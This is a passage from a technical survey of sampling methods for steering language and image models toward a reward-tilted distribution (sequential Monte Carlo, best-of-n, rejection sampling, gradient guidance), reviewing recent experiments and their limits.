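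The exponential lower bound describes the worst scorer with a given Bellman error ε, and other scorers with the same ε may be harmless. For example, a scorer that doubles all the ideal scores at even steps and halves them at odd steps has a Bellman error of 3, but it never changes which candidates SMC copies.

Even when every score is within a constant factor of the ideal, a fixed number of particles will not do for outputs of every length. Golowich and colleagues prove this for all methods without lookahead, meaning methods that never use scores from later steps to decide which particles to keep at the current one. If scores can be wrong by a factor of up to e³, or about 20, then with no more than

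log H / (4 log log H)

particles, a method of this kind can almost entirely miss a set of outputs to which the target gives at least half its probability. The formula grows extremely slowly and gives only 1.3 particles for a million steps, so it matters as a statement of principle. Ordinary SMC, the version with rejection, and any other method that judges particles only by their scores so far are all subject to it.

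Many systems use a single particle, choosing each next step with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the new score, and never reweight or go back. This is exact with an ideal scorer. For an imperfect scorer, Zhu and Lu bound the total variation error by 2Hε, and more sampling of this kind does not reduce the error because there are no weights to correct it. They recommend generating whole outputs repeatedly and using an accept-or-reject rule to move from one to the next, which reduces the error geometrically with the number of repetitions.

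Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, give an example of how step-by-step choices go wrong. They wanted completions that suit both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and compared multiplying the probabilities under the two prompts token by token with multiplying them for whole completions. Multiplying token by token put too much probability on bland phrases such as "a great guy", which start with words that fit both prompts, while multiplying for whole completions favored Carl Sagan.

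### Returning the top-scoring particle

Errors from too few particles or a misleading scorer vanish as n grows, but changing the final step can cause an error that grows with n. Many systems return the particle with the highest final score instead of drawing one at random according to the weights. Golowich and colleagues describe this as typical for mathematics problems, where the aim is just to find a correct answer. It amounts to running best-of-n on the final population, which adds a selection step that is not part of the target.

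The table gives the probability of returning B in the two-opening example, for which the target value is 0.75.

| Particles | By weight, correct scorer | By weight, swapped scorer | Top-scoring, correct scorer | Top-scoring, swapped scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.450 | 0.719 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.544 | 0.920 | 0.639 |
| 8 | 0.724 | 0.640 | 0.994 | 0.842 |
| 16 | 0.738 | 0.699 | >0.999 | 0.971 |

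When SMC samples the returned particle by weight, the probability approaches the target of 0.75 from below with either scorer, but much more slowly with the swapped one. When SMC returns the top-scoring particle, the probability goes to 1. With the swapped scorer, it passes 0.75 somewhere between four and eight particles. Near that point, the average reward would look right even though the scorer is wrong and the final step is too greedy.

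Another cause of overshooting is that some implementations skip the division in operation 2. Giannone and colleagues describe a common version that resamples in proportion to the exponential of the current score without dividing by that of the previous score. The weights no longer telescope, so early scores count again at every later step, and the algorithm targets a distribution that multiplies the scores of all the steps together. With two openings and the correct scorer, the preference for B counts twice, so the final odds are 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, and SMC with unlimited particles returns B 90% of the time. With two particles, the probability of B is 0.672, which is closer to the intended 0.75 than the 0.625 that the correct weights give. The error in the weights happens to offset part of the error from having too few particles, but adding particles would remove this offset.

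### When to resample, and what it costs

SMC does not have to resample at every step. A common rule, used in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), is to resample only when the effective sample size (ESS) of the weights falls below a threshold. Until then, each particle's weight is multiplied by the new factor at every step. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) points out that a threshold of zero turns resampling off. SMC then reduces to importance sampling, and the intermediate scorer has no effect. If it samples one output in proportion to the weights, it is equivalent to soft best-of-n.

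A typical threshold is n/2. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ESS cannot fall below n/2 unless the largest weight is more than 3 + √8 (about 5.8) times the smallest. In the two-opening example, the weights differ by a factor of only 3, so SMC would never resample and the swapped scorer would do no harm. A threshold therefore protects against mildly wrong scorers, but it does little against a confidently wrong one, because the scorer's confidence makes the weights uneven and triggers resampling.

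The ESS also doesn't measure how many lines of descent resampling has removed. Suppose 16 particles have equal weights, so the ESS is 16. If SMC resamples them anyway by independent draws, each particle has a (15/16)^16, or 36%, chance of getting no copies, and on average only 10.3 of the 16 survive. The ESS is still 16 because, as Ahmadi and colleagues emphasize, it measures how unequal the weights are, and independent resampling makes them equal again however many lines of descent have died out.

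Over many rounds, these losses leave all the surviving particles with a single common ancestor. *Path storage in the particle filter* (Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler, 2013) proves that for n particles with bounded weights, the expected number of rounds back to this ancestor is at most of order n·log n, however long the run. *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (Koskela, Johansen and Jenkins, 2018) shows that for large n the family tree approaches the Kingman coalescent, a standard model from population genetics. Under this model, 16 particles with equal weights would have a common ancestor about 30 rounds back.

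Resampling schemes that distribute the copies more evenly slow this down. When all weights are equal, systematic resampling copies each particle once, so none are lost. Brown, Johansen and colleagues (2020) find in *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* that when weights vary, a broad class of these schemes has the same limiting tree on a different time scale.

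Losing ancestors does not necessarily distort the output distribution. In the example with 100 good or bad steps, all 16 particles almost certainly share their first steps by the end, yet the output distribution is close to the target because the shared opening varies across runs in nearly the right proportions. The loss matters when the early scores turn out to be wrong at later steps, since the weights can only shift probability among the openings that are left. It also matters to anyone who wants several answers from one run, because particles with a common ancestor are not independent attempts.

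Ahmadi and colleagues tested two diffusion language models, which fill in masked text a block at a time, on school mathematics problems. They started each run with 16 particles, used the model's own confidence as the score, and resampled when the ESS fell below 8. On average, 5.2 of the original particles still had descendants at the end in one model, and 1.1 in the other. Each answer had only eight blocks, so the other particles probably died out more because of very uneven weights than because of the number of resampling rounds.

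For the first model, systematic resampling raised the number of survivors from 5.2 to 6.2, and a scheme called Chopthin raised it to 7.5. Chopthin splits the heaviest particles and randomly drops some of the lightest until the largest weight is at most about 5.8 times the smallest. The particles then carry their unequal weights forward. On average, each particle's descendants have the same total weight as the particle had, so the limiting distribution does not change.

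Also raising every weight to at least 1/16 of the largest before resampling increased the number to 10.0. Unlike Chopthin itself, this floor changes the weights in a way that later steps do not undo. It favours particles with low scores. If those scores are accurate, this moves the output away from the intended distribution, but if they are wrong, it preserves openings that would otherwise have disappeared. Giannone and colleagues make a similar trade-off by flattening the resampling probabilities early in a solution whenever the ESS is low. They also test a limited form of lookahead, which generates and scores one further step from each particle and uses that score when deciding which particles to copy.

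## What happens when resampling is applied to language models?

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) usually improves language models' answers, but few experiments show whether it brings their distribution closer to the target. Researchers can rarely sample from the target, so most measure proxy reward or the share of correct answers instead.

### A target that can be sampled

Golowich and colleagues built a prompt-switching task in which sampling from the target is easy. It uses one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with two prompts. The base model P is the model's output distribution under the first prompt, and the target T is its distribution under the second. The weight exp(βr) of an output is then its probability under the second prompt divided by its probability under the first. The same ratio for a partial output is its ideal score, so the researchers can make the scorer exactly right, or wrong by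 a chosen amount.

Total variation distance is still infeasible to compute because there are too many possible texts. They instead took the log-probability of each token under both prompts and compared its average in SMC outputs with its average in true samples from T. This is an incomplete measure of distance from the target, since two distributions can have the same averages and still differ.

One experiment used a perfect scorer. The base prompt asked for a short story, and 50 target prompts asked for the same story in different styles, such as a news article. With 32 particles and texts of 32 tokens, the error tended to increase with the target's KL divergence per token from the base model. This divergence is a proxy for the per-step coverage C in the theorem from the previous section.

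Another experiment used the same model as the base and the target, and varied only the scorer. A single draw from the base model was therefore already an exact sample from the target, so selection could only make the result worse. The scorer favoured one of 50 other styles early in the text, and this bias faded to zero by the 64th token. The error of SMC with 32 particles grew with the divergence between the ideal intermediate distributions and the scorer's.

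The error also fell as the number of particles rose from 2 to 128. SMC was more accurate than best-of-n and than choosing one token at a time with the scorer. Best-of-n is a weak baseline here because it does not target T, and soft best-of-n would have been a fairer comparison. The theorem correctly predicts which factors matter, but its bound is useless in these experiments, where the chi-squared scorer errors were much larger than n.

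### More correct answers from a worse scorer

For mathematics problems, Golowich and colleagues set the reward to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and used the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers as the target. The base model was a Qwen2.5 model with about one billion parameters, and a process reward model with seven billion parameters scored the partial solutions. Both SMC and best-of-n returned the highest-scoring of 32 candidates.

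They ran each method 100 times on every problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-n on the vast majority of the problems. The results were similar on AIME, a harder American competition. Earlier studies had reported only averages, which could have hidden large losses on some problems.

These results measure task accuracy, which can rule out closeness to this target but cannot establish it. The target returns only correct answers, so the total variation distance between a sampler and the target is at least the sampler's error rate. But a sampler that always returned the same correct solution would have perfect accuracy and could still be very far from the target.

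Golowich and colleagues also varied how sharply the scorer separated good partial solutions from bad ones on ten MATH500 problems, this time returning a random particle. Scorers with a larger chi-squared error often gave higher accuracy, the opposite of what the theory suggests. They suspect that a sharper scorer removes more of the wrong partial solutions but gives too little weight to some of the right ones.

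A scorer with a larger chi-squared error can still have more particles that lead to a correct answer. Suppose a third of partial solutions use method A, a third use method B, and a third contain a mistake. Both methods always succeed, so the ideal intermediate distribution is half A and half B. A scorer that scores all three groups equally has a chi-squared error of 0.5, and 67% of its particles lead to a correct answer. A scorer that gives A 98% of the probability and the other two groups 1% each has an error of 24, but 99% of its particles lead to a correct answer.

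If any correct answer will do, closeness to the target is a stricter goal than the user needs. Golowich and colleagues suggest requiring only that the sampler cover some part of the target. Closeness still makes sense when the variety of answers matters, or when the KL penalty is there to guard against a flawed reward model. The experiment also has a small sample of ten problems, and it does not separate the two effects of a sharper scorer, which selects more strongly but less accurately.

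### Premature collapse

A sharp scorer helps only if it is right about which partial solutions to drop. Giannone and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which SMC commits too early to a few solutions that later fail. To see how evenly the particles share the weight, they tracked the effective sample size (ESS) divided by n and the normalized entropy,

−Σ w·log w / log n,

where w is a particle's share of the weight. The entropy is 1 when the shares are equal and 0 when one particle has all the weight.

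The process reward model's overconfident scores made the weights uneven early on. On AIME 2025, a higher normalized ESS correlated with more correct answers. This correlation pools runs with different numbers of particles, so it is only suggestive evidence that collapse causes the failures.

Their main remedy, entropic annealing, flattens the resampling weights when the ESS is low. A particle with score r gets a weight proportional to exp(r/τ), where the temperature at step t of at most H steps is

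τ = (n/ESS) · (1 − t/H).

They apply this only in the first half of a solution, and only when the ESS is at most n/2. Under these conditions τ is at least 1, so the change never makes the weights less even.

Suppose the scorer gives one of eight particles a 95% chance of success and the other seven 50%, and r is the log-odds of success. The top-scoring particle then has 73% of the weight and gets 5.8 of the 8 copies on average. The ESS is 1.8, so τ is 4.4 at the start of the solution. Annealing reduces that particle's share to 22%, or 1.8 copies. Later steps don't undo this flattening, so annealing also changes the distribution that SMC approaches with many particles.

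Giannone and colleagues measured task accuracy and used the same process reward model to pick the final answer. On samples of 128 problems from three of the harder benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 8, 3 and 2 more problems with annealing than with ordinary SMC. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1, 2 and 1.

The table gives their results on AIME, which has 30 problems each year. The accuracy columns are averages over runs with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles. The last two columns give the change in accuracy when the average is weighted toward large or small numbers of particles.

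| Model | AIME year | Ordinary SMC | With annealing | Change, favouring large n | Change, favouring small n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2024 | 9.0% | 11.2% | +5.9 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 21.6% | 21.0% | +0.2 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2024 | 12.2% | 11.4% | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2024 | 20.4% | 25.0% | +8.4 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2025 | 4.5% | 7.3% | +3.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2025 | 19.8% | 25.1% | +7.2 | +4.4 |
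| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 16.4% | 18.4% | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2025 | 18.6% | 20.8% | +4.0 | −0.7 |

The paper says annealing helps most with few particles, but its results suggest the opposite. In all eight rows, the change in accuracy from annealing is better when the average gives more weight to large n than to small n. In four rows, annealing lowers accuracy when the average gives more weight to small n. Perhaps two or four particles have little variety to preserve, so flattening mainly weakens the selection. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, because each figure averages only five runs and a single problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points.

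Annealing seems to help more with long solutions. When Qwen3-1.7B could write up to about 4,000 tokens on AIME 2025, ordinary SMC reached 20.0% and annealing 18.9%. With 12,000 tokens, ordinary SMC reached 26.6% and annealing 38.9%. Best-of-n reached 28.8% at the longer limit, slightly ahead of ordinary SMC, as one would expect if SMC was discarding good solutions too early.

### Looking ahead before copying

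Giannone and colleagues also tested one-step look-ahead, which multiplies a particle's weight by the score of a trial step. Look-ahead with annealing beat ordinary SMC in all four Qwen3 tests on AIME, by 1.3 to 5.2 points. The comparison is at equal n, which favors look-ahead because every trial step takes extra computation. However, on AIME 2024, look-ahead with annealing needed only a quarter to a half as many particles to match annealing alone.

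After resampling, the method in *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) finds the duplicated particles with low scores and proposes a new final block of text for each. It then generates two continuations of each version, old and new, to look further ahead, and applies an accept-or-reject rule to the results to decide whether to switch to the new block.

The experiments used 16 particles and three seven-billion-parameter models. Compared with SMC with the same scorer but without these additions, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 71.0% to 79.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 75.6% to 78.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 51.6% to 60.4% for DeepSeek-Math-7B. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, accuracy rose by 9 to 15 points.

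The additions use more computation per particle, so the authors also compared methods by the number of tokens generated, on 82 programming tasks. SMC without the additions and best-of-n both levelled off at 73%, while the full method reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem. But best-of-n ranked candidates by their likelihood, whereas both versions of SMC could run unit tests, so the experiment is weak evidence of how best-of-n would do with the same reward. It also doesn't measure closeness to a target, because the resampling and the accept-or-reject rule have different targets.

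### Resampling without a reward model

If overconfident reward models cause collapse, one option is to resample without them. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) resample according to the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, making more copies of particles whose predictions are more certain. They tested a model with four billion parameters on the hardest quarter of AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. The share of correct answers among 16 particles was on average 6.1 percentage points higher than among 16 independent samples, with the largest gain on the 2026 problems, from 5.6% to 14.7%. These results again measure task accuracy. They call the weights heuristic and do not define a target, so distance from a target cannot be measured.

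In *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to diffusion language models. They weight each particle by the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it filled in, and return the particle with the highest weight. With four particles and answers of up to 256 tokens, average accuracy on four mathematics and programming benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 52.1% for LLaDA-1.5 and from 51.9% to 56.4% for Dream-7B. The baseline was a single run of the same model, which used roughly a quarter of the computation.

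Another approach keeps the target and changes only the resampling. Chopthin, described in the previous section, preserves more lines of descent by letting particles keep unequal weights. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues tested it with 32 particles on three models and five benchmarks in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026). Their target is proportional to P², the tilted distribution for the reward log P at β = 1.

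With Chopthin, the final population contained a correct answer more often in 13 of the 15 settings. But when SMC returned one particle according to the weights, accuracy rose in seven settings, fell in six and stayed the same in two. The mixed effect on accuracy is unsurprising, since the target does not depend on which answers are correct.

Majority voting over the distinct solutions improved accuracy more consistently, but the winner of a vote is not a sample from the target. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 29.8% with ordinary SMC to 40.4% with Chopthin and voting. Ordinary sampling from the same model scored 39.9%, so most of this gain recovered accuracy that SMC had lost.

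### Accepting or rejecting one step at a time

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids competition between particles by extending only one output. It starts from an exact but slow procedure that applies rejection sampling at every step. The sampler accepts a proposed step with probability ψ/M, where ψ is the score of the extended output and M is an upper limit on all scores. With an ideal scorer, the finished output follows T. But M must be at least as large as the score of the best possible partial output, so the sampler rejects nearly every proposal when the current partial output is ordinary.

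The method replaces M with a baseline b that depends on the current partial output. The baseline estimates how high the next step's score is likely to be, and the sampler accepts a proposed step with probability min(1, ψ/b).

Suppose the next step is good or bad with equal probability, with scores of 3 and 1, while some other partial output could reach 81. With M = 81, the sampler needs 40.5 proposals on average. With a baseline of b = 3, it needs only 1.5 and chooses the good step 75% of the time, as the target requires. A baseline of b = 2 is too low. The sampler then needs 1.33 proposals but undershoots the target, choosing the good step only 67% of the time, because the good step would need an acceptance probability of 3/2 and a probability cannot exceed 1.

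With one particle, the variant of SMC with rejection in the previous section works much like Madhow and colleagues' method. Its baseline is the current score times a fixed number η, whereas they learn theirs from data.

The user chooses δ, the permitted probability that the score of a proposed step exceeds the baseline. Write V for log ψ and let log b = f + s, where f is a learned function of the partial output and s is a constant for each step. Chernoff's inequality states that for any λ > 0,

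Pr( V − f ≥ s ) ≤ exp(−λs) · E[ exp(λ(V − f)) ].

Setting the right side equal to δ determines s. Training then chooses f and λ (with λ above 2) to minimize

J = (1/λ) · [ log E exp(λ(V − f)) + log E exp(−λ(V − f)) + 2·log(1/δ) ],

which is small when f predicts the next score well. Training runs from the first step to the last, because each baseline affects which partial outputs reach the next step.

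Let T̂ be the distribution that the exact procedure would produce with the same learned scorer. The guarantee is

TV(Q, T̂) ≤ 2δ/(1−c)² · Σ exp( J_t + 2ε ),

where the sum runs over the steps and J_t is the smallest achievable J at step t. From any partial output, a proposed step exceeds the baseline with probability at most c, and ε allows for limited training data. The expected number of proposals at a step is at most exp(J_t + 2ε)/(1−c)². If V varies around its mean by about σ, with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, then J_t is at most 2σ·√(2·log(1/δ)) for small δ. The error bound then shrinks almost in proportion to δ, while the bound on the cost grows slowly.

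In the main language-model experiment, however, δ is 0.5 and there are 32 steps, so the right side is at least 32. Since a total variation distance cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative there. Another bound covers the distance from T̂ to the true target T, but at the strongest tilt in the experiments it multiplies the scorer's error by more than 200 million.

### Fewer queries than best-of-2

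Madhow and colleagues prompted LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion language model, to write a story of three sentences beginning with A, B and C. Each correct first letter earned a reward of 1/3. A query is one call to LLaDA, and generating a single story without guidance takes 32 queries.

| Method | Mean reward | Perfect stories | Queries per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.766 | 52.0% | 32 |
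| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 74.6% | 64 |
| Exact procedure, β = 2 | 0.822 | 64.4% | 50 |
| Learned baselines, β = 2 | 0.827 | 65.0% | 37 |
| Exact procedure, β = 3.3 | 0.863 | 70.6% | 63 |
| Learned baselines, β = 3.3 | 0.885 | 74.2% | 39 |
| Exact procedure, β = 10 | 0.923 | 83.2% | 403 |
| Learned baselines, β = 10 | 0.917 | 81.8% | 51 |

The learned baselines use 25% to 87% fewer queries than the exact procedure and get about the same rewards. Compared with best-of-2, they use 20% fewer queries at β = 10, with a slightly higher reward, and 40% fewer at β = 3.3, with a slightly lower one. The paper's headline saving of 20–40% is relative to best-of-2 only.

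The experiment measures reward and how closely the rewards match those under T̂. It does not measure distance from T, but the table allows a rough check. The base model writes a perfect story 52% of the time, and the other stories earn at most 2/3. At β = 10, the true target would therefore return a perfect story at least 96% of the time. The exact procedure returns one only 83% of the time, so both methods undershoot T, mostly because of the learned scorer.

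Ordinary rejection sampling on finished stories would avoid this error because it uses no intermediate scorer. It would accept every perfect story, so at β = 10 it would need fewer than two stories on average, or about 60 queries, to draw an exact sample from T. The task is so easy that it gives little evidence that selection at each step is needed.

Learned baselines are more useful when good outputs are rare. In a two-dimensional test where only 0.1% of the base model's samples received a reward, they used 5.5 times as much compute as a single draw, while best-of-n needed about 40 draws for a similar result.

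The method also raised the proxy reward on 102 prompts that were not used in training. The gain was 0.50 standard deviations, using 1.75 times the compute of a single sample. Best-of-2 gained 0.55 with twice the compute. Randomly drawing one or two candidates, with the same average compute as the method, would gain about 0.41.

### Reward and diversity under SMC

Madhow and colleagues also ran SMC on the story task at β = 10, with the same scorer and many combinations of particle numbers and ESS thresholds. More frequent resampling raised the reward but made the stories within a run more alike, with fewer distinct four-token sequences. SMC reached high rewards only by losing diversity in this way. As with lost ancestors, this loss of diversity need not distort the distribution of a single story from each run.

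To test this, they compared the distribution of rewards under SMC with that of the exact procedure. SMC's distribution was further from the exact one than the learned baselines' were for every number of particles, even with the best threshold for each. But each SMC estimate came from only five runs. If all the particles in a run ended with the same reward, five runs would amount to five samples, and a sampler that wrote perfect stories at the right rate of 83% would still appear to be off by 13 percentage points on average. This noise can make the gap look larger, while picking the best threshold makes it look smaller, so it is hard to tell how much of the measured gap is real.

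## Do image models reach the tilted distribution?

Image models usually don't reach the tilted distribution in the few experiments where researchers know the exact target or can estimate it. Steering by reward gradients can overshoot the target within one kind of image, and resampling tends to keep too few kinds of image. The clearest success uses a reward so simple that the tilted model has an exact formula.

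### Scoring a half-denoised image

Most image generators are diffusion models or closely related flow models. They start from random noise, and a neural network removes it in steps, between 28 and 250 of them in most of the image experiments below. An unfinished output is therefore a whole image that is still noisy, and a reward model trained on clean images cannot score it reliably. The ideal score is the same as for text, the average of exp(βr) over all the ways the base model might finish. As a shortcut, most methods have the network predict the finished image in a single step and use the reward model to score that prediction.

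The prediction is the average of all the possible finished images. Near the end of denoising, these images are almost identical, so their average is a good guess. At the start they have little in common, and their average may resemble none of them. For example, if a model's outputs are single numbers that cluster around −5 and 5, the prediction from pure noise is 0, which the model almost never produces.

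*Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen et al., 2025) tested the shortcut on a model of simple two-dimensional data. The predictions were accurate at low noise but essentially random at the highest noise levels. Finishing the sample once and scoring the result did not solve the problem. Measured against an average over 1,000 completions, both kinds of score had high bias and variance, which generally grew with the noise.

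### What the methods aim at

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal et al., 2025) introduced Feynman–Kac steering, which applies sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) to denoising. The particles are partially denoised images, and their resampling weights are called potentials. *SteerX* (2025), which uses the method to generate 3D scenes, states that the target is correct only if the potentials along an image's denoising path multiply to exp(βr).

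A common choice is the difference potential,

exp( β·( r̂_new − r̂_old ) ),

where r̂ is the reward of the predicted image before and after a step. If the first potential is exp(βr̂) for the starting noise, these potentials telescope like the SMC weights for text. The max potential instead uses the highest predicted reward so far. It protects particles that looked good at an earlier step, but the final potential must then divide out the excess. With either choice, the output follows the target T in the limit of many particles.

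Published scores for Feynman–Kac steering are often those of the best particle rather than one drawn by weight. In their text-to-image comparisons, Jain and colleagues recorded the highest reward for each prompt. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did the same for two of its three measures. Because of this extra selection step, we can infer little from these scores about how close SMC itself comes to T.

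Other methods also change the denoising steps, shifting the mean of each step toward higher predicted reward. The shift is β·s² times the gradient of the predicted reward, where s² is the variance of the noise added at that step. Particles then reach high-reward regions more often, but they no longer come from the base model. The Twisted Diffusion Sampler (TDS) corrects its weights for this, so its limit is still T. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) applies the gradient to a single image and has no weights to correct its errors.

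Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), designed to avoid over-optimizing the reward, adds tempering to this scheme. It multiplies the reward in the intermediate scores by a factor that changes during denoising (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026, *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*). If the factor rises from near 0 to 1, the unreliable early predictions have little influence and the final target stays the same.

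### Why guidance overshoots

In principle, gradients can produce an exact sample from T without selection. Let h be the ideal score of a partly denoised image. Adding the right multiple of the gradient of log h to every step turns the base model into the tilted one, provided the steps are random enough that the finished image doesn't depend on the starting noise.

Computing h exactly is intractable, so practitioners use a plug-in estimate, the average of exp(βr) over k sampled endings, often with k = 1. With one ending, the logarithm cancels the exponential, so the guidance follows the gradient of the average reward instead of the gradient of log h. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that this substitution alone causes overshooting, even with a perfect reward and very small steps.

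In one of their test cases, the base model is a two-dimensional normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.5 in each direction. The reward is minus the squared distance to a point 2.5 units away, and β is 3. Their formulas give the following results, where the mean is measured along the line towards that point.

| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Expected reward | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
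| Base model | 0 | 0.5 | −7.25 | 0 |
| Target | 1.88 | 0.125 | −0.64 | 4.2 |
| Guidance, k = 1 | 3.07 | 0.025 | −0.38 | 11.5 |

Guidance overshoots the target in both reward and divergence. Its samples go past the point where the reward is highest, and their variance is a fifth of the target's. For a base variance of v, the target's variance is v/(1 + 2βv) and the guided samples' variance is v·exp(−2βv).

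A weaker constant β does not fix the problem. At β = 1.39 the variance is correct, but the mean is 2.23 instead of 1.88. Using more endings helps slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using k endings instead of one moves the samples by at most a constant times √(log k). If eight endings moved them as far as this bound allows, moving them twice as far would take at least 8⁴, or 4,096, endings.

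The exact guidance is weaker while the ending is still uncertain. For a normal distribution with equal variances, it equals the one-ending guidance with β replaced by

β / ( 1 + 2β·u ),

where u is the variance of the finished sample given the current one. In the example, the strength starts at 0.75 and rises to 3 as u falls to zero. This correction, called reward damping, costs nothing and is exact here. For real images, u is unknown, and the user tunes a parameter in its place.

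Dandapanthula and Boffi tried damping on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. When they rewarded blueness, ordinary guidance turned a picture of an artist by candlelight into a flat blue image without the artist or the candles. Damped guidance produced a very blue picture that kept both. These comparisons are suggestive, but they rest on looking at four images per setting, without an exact target. The damped runs also used a nominal β of 100, while the ordinary runs used 50 or 100.

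### Choosing between two modes

Guidance can also undershoot by failing to move probability between separate groups of outputs, or modes. In an example by Dandapanthula and Boffi, the base model draws half its samples from a normal distribution around μ and half from one around −μ. The reward is 0 for non-negative outputs and −R for negative ones. In their notation, where λ is our β, the probabilities of a non-negative output are:

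- 1/(1 + exp(−λR)) under the exact tilt
- 1/2 under plug-in guidance, for any finite k
- 1 − 2^(−n) under best-of-n applied to guided samples.

Guidance has no effect here because the reward is flat on both sides of zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Best-of-n uses the reward itself and needs no gradient. As in the earlier example with two equally likely answers, it would match the target exactly at

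n = log₂( 1 + exp(λR) ).

Best-of-n undershoots the target for smaller n and overshoots it for larger n. The table gives the whole numbers on either side.

| λR | Target probability | Crossover n | Last undershoot | First overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.9 | n = 1: 0.500 | n = 2: 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 3.1 | n = 3: 0.875 | n = 4: 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 4.4 | n = 4: 0.938 | n = 5: 0.969 |
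| 5 | 0.9933 | 7.2 | n = 7: 0.9922 | n = 8: 0.9961 |

In the authors' experiment with λR = 5, guidance alone ended in the right mode 50.2% of the time, best-of-4 93.1% and best-of-8 99.6%. The target gives the worse mode a 0.7% chance, so seven or eight samples come very close to it, while 32 would reduce that chance to practically zero.

The probability of 1/2 depends on the jump in the reward. The average reward of a half-finished sample changes smoothly as the sample moves, because its chance of ending in the right mode changes. But plug-in guidance differentiates the reward of each sampled ending, and a tiny movement almost never carries an ending across the jump, so its gradients miss this change. If the reward rose steeply but smoothly, the gradients would average to the correct slope of the average reward, although most of that slope would come from rare endings between the modes.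 Guidance could then favour the right mode, as it did in the paper's own test with a smooth, bell-shaped reward.

A more realistic test used FLUX.1 to generate a diner whose neon sign should read "ECLIPSE". The reward came from a vision-language model's answer to whether the sign was clearly legible. Without guidance, the vision-language model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.78. Ordinary guidance, which was meant to raise this probability, lowered it to 0.63, while damped guidance raised it to 0.83. Best-of-16 without guidance reached 0.90, and adding damped guidance raised that only to 0.91. Each setting had just 20 images, so the small differences mean little, but most of the improvement clearly came from selection.

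### Comparisons with a known target

Jain and colleagues built tests in which T is known or nearly known, and compared several samplers with their own method, Diffusion Tree Sampling (DTS). DTS stores every half-denoised image it generates in a tree. On each pass it walks down from the root, choosing among the children of an image in proportion to exp(βv), where v is a child's estimated value. It adds a new branch, finishes the image and scores it. Then it works back up the tree, setting each value to

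v = (1/β)·log( average of exp(βv) over the children ).

The rewards of finished images thus correct the early estimates, and later passes can return to a branch that looked poor at first, whereas Feynman–Kac steering cannot revisit a particle it has dropped. Jain and colleagues prove that, if rewards are bounded, the output distribution of DTS converges to T as the number of passes grows. On two-dimensional problems with known targets, DTS matched the correct proportions more closely than SMC, TDS, DAS or gradient guidance did.

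The image experiments started from models that generate all ten classes of MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The reward was the log of a classifier's probability for the desired class, with β = 1. This makes exp(r) the class probability, so by Bayes' rule T is the distribution of images in that class, and real images of the class can stand in for it. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of two image collections and is lower when the collections are more alike. Each method used a million network evaluations.

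| Method | FID, one digit | FID, odd or even digits | FID, CIFAR-10 | Mean reward, CIFAR-10 | Diversity, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 0.359 | 0.123 | 0.486 | −0.002 | 0.551 |
| SMC | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.313 | −0.102 | 0.487 |
| TDS | 0.087 | 0.053 | 0.487 | −0.046 | 0.469 |
| DAS | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.241 | −0.584 | 0.530 |
| DTS | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.195 | −0.305 | 0.542 |

Adding gradients to SMC, as TDS does, raised both the reward and the distance from the real images in all three settings. Tempering in DAS then reduced that distance by 40–55%. DPS had the highest rewards on CIFAR-10 but was one of the least faithful samplers, often producing images outside the range of the base model.

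SMC and TDS also concentrated on a few kinds of image. When asked for even digits, TDS produced too many twos and too few fours. Even an exact sampler would not have an FID of zero, because the reference is imperfect, especially for CIFAR-10, where the classifier was about 85% accurate. But DTS had the lowest FID in every column, and it matched the best of the other methods with as little as a tenth of the computation.

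### An exact tilt for simple rewards

In *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026) avoided both selection and gradients. They trained a diffusion model to generate an image together with its CLIP embedding, a vector z that summarizes the image's content. The LAION aesthetic score, a common measure of how attractive people find an image, is a linear function of this vector.

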